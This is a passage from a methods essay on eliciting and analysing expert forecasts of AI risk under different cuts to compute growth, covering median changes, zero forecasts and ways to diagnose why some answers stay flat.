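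The change in a group's median forecast can overstate or understate how much its members respond. Suppose five experts put the risk at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 per cent with no cut, and a large cut changes only the middle expert's forecast, from 1 to 0.5 per cent. The median halves although four of the five experts did not change their forecasts. Now suppose that 40 of 100 experts think a severe cut halves the risk, 40 think it doubles the risk by driving research into secret projects, and 20 see no change. If the two camps started from similar forecasts, the median barely changes although 80 experts responded, much as the economists' opposing predictions about lost wallets cancelled out. The headline figure should therefore be the median of the individual changes, reported with their spread, rather than the change in the median.

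Analysts need to decide in advance how to handle forecasts of zero, because zero has no logarithm. They often add a small constant to every answer, but the choice of constant can determine the result. If an expert forecasts 0.1 per cent without a cut and zero with one, adding 0.001 percentage points to both makes the risk fall about 100-fold, while adding 0.00001 makes it fall about 10,000-fold. Morris notes that people often treat a very small chance as if it were none, so many who answer zero will not mean it literally. The form can give anyone who types zero a choice between "impossible" and "less than one in a million". The analyst can then treat the second answer as an unknown value below one in a million, and test how much the result depends on the value assumed.

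An expert who answers zero at all five levels, including the level without a cut, belongs in a separate group. A risk of zero can't fall, so these answers contain no evidence about sensitivity to size. The same goes for an expert who says AI will "never" complete the project even at full growth. Dates after 2100 are less of a problem, since a median can include them without the exact year and survival analysis can use them to estimate slopes.

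### Why an answer is flat

Slopes show which experts gave flat answers, but not why. Four imaginary experts might each put the risk in 2035 at 1 per cent with no cut, a 50 per cent cut and a 90 per cent cut. The fourth expert answered on a badly designed form whose smallest option above zero was 1 per cent.

| | Neglect of size | Small expected effect | Disbelief in the cut | Limited scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
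| Risk implied by own model (0%, 50%, 90%) | 1, 0.25, 0.08 | 1, 0.9, 0.8 | 1, 0.25, 0.08 | 1, 0.25, 0.08 |
| Reason given | Less compute helps, but AI stays dangerous | Models of 2027 will be capable enough for the attack I fear | Some countries would cheat | Far safer, though not completely safe |
| Cut expected in practice | As stated | As stated | 5% in both cases | As stated |
| Forecast after follow-up | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 1, 0.9, 0.8 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.25, 0.08 on a finer form |

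An expert who expects a small effect is easy to recognise if the first session asked the right questions. Such an expert will already have said that the risk would hardly grow between 2027 and 2035, so a nearly flat forecast follows from their own answers, and rounding explains any remaining flatness. Without those answers, the only evidence would be a reason given alongside the forecast, which is weak evidence because people can think of a good reason for almost any number they have just given.

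To detect disbelief and correct for it, the tester can ask how large a cut the expert pictured. Suppose someone with a baseline wait of four years answers 5, 5.7, 6.2 and 6.2 years for the four cuts. Between no cut and the 90 per cent cut, the slope is −0.19, which looks like severe insensitivity. But this expert expected smuggling and pictured real cuts of 20, 30, 35 and 35 per cent. Against those figures, the slope is −1, so the expert applied the proportional model correctly, but to smaller cuts than the survey specified.

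Asking this after the forecasts lets experts use doubt to justify an answer they have already given, as some respondents to the Norwegian oil-spill survey may have done. But asking it first can lead them to doubt a cut they would otherwise have accepted. The tester can ask half the panel before the forecasts and half after and check whether the reported cuts differ.

When a form's scale is too limited, answers cluster at the lowest or highest value it allows. Giving those experts a finer form solves the problem if the form caused it. But some people think in coarse probabilities and will type 1 per cent on any form. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI causing human extinction and put the chance at "maybe like 15%". Someone who uses 15 per cent to mean "low" may see no meaningful difference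 between 1 and 0.08 per cent. The questions about lightning and stings can identify such experts.

Neglect of size is what remains when the other three explanations fail, which makes it the easiest to diagnose by mistake. A follow-up gives it a more direct test by showing experts the arithmetic implied by their own beliefs:

> You estimated that halving compute growth would halve the pace of AI progress, and that the risk in 2031 without a cut would be 0.25 per cent. Together, these imply a risk of about 0.25 per cent in 2035 with a 50 per cent cut. You answered 1 per cent. Would you change any of these figures, or do you think they are compatible?

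An expert who lowers the forecast to 0.3 per cent probably had not worked through the size of the cut. An expert who keeps it at 1 per cent and explains that the added danger comes from wider use of existing models has a reason that the benchmark left out. It is harder to interpret the response of an expert who changes the estimate about compute instead. The expert may have seen from the arithmetic that the first answer was careless, or may be adjusting a belief to protect the forecast.

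Some people will revise because they think they are expected to. A randomly chosen half of the experts with flat answers should therefore see their forecasts again and have the same chance to revise them, but without seeing the arithmetic. If 60 of 100 revise after seeing the arithmetic and 20 of 100 revise without it, the arithmetic accounts for about 40 of the 60. Even these 40 may have followed the survey's calculation because it was in front of them, so it is worth asking for a fresh forecast a few weeks later, for a cut they have not seen, such as 60 per cent.

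Experts who revise their forecasts may have originally ignored the intervention's size, or noticed it but been unsure how to account for it. Asking for a certainty rating after each original forecast can help distinguish these explanations, because the attenuation model predicts that the least certain experts' forecasts will vary least with size. The ratings won't settle individual cases, however.

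Written reasons can support these diagnoses if the people who classify them can't see the forecasts. Two analysts could sort the reasons independently and a third could settle disagreements, which is how the tournament's organisers classified applicants by expertise. The reasons for the first level are the most useful, because experts write them before they know that they will be asked about other sizes. If an expert mentions how much compute would be left, that is good evidence that they considered the size of the cut. Omitting it is weaker evidence that they didn't, since a busy researcher may do the calculation and write only "slower progress, lower risk".
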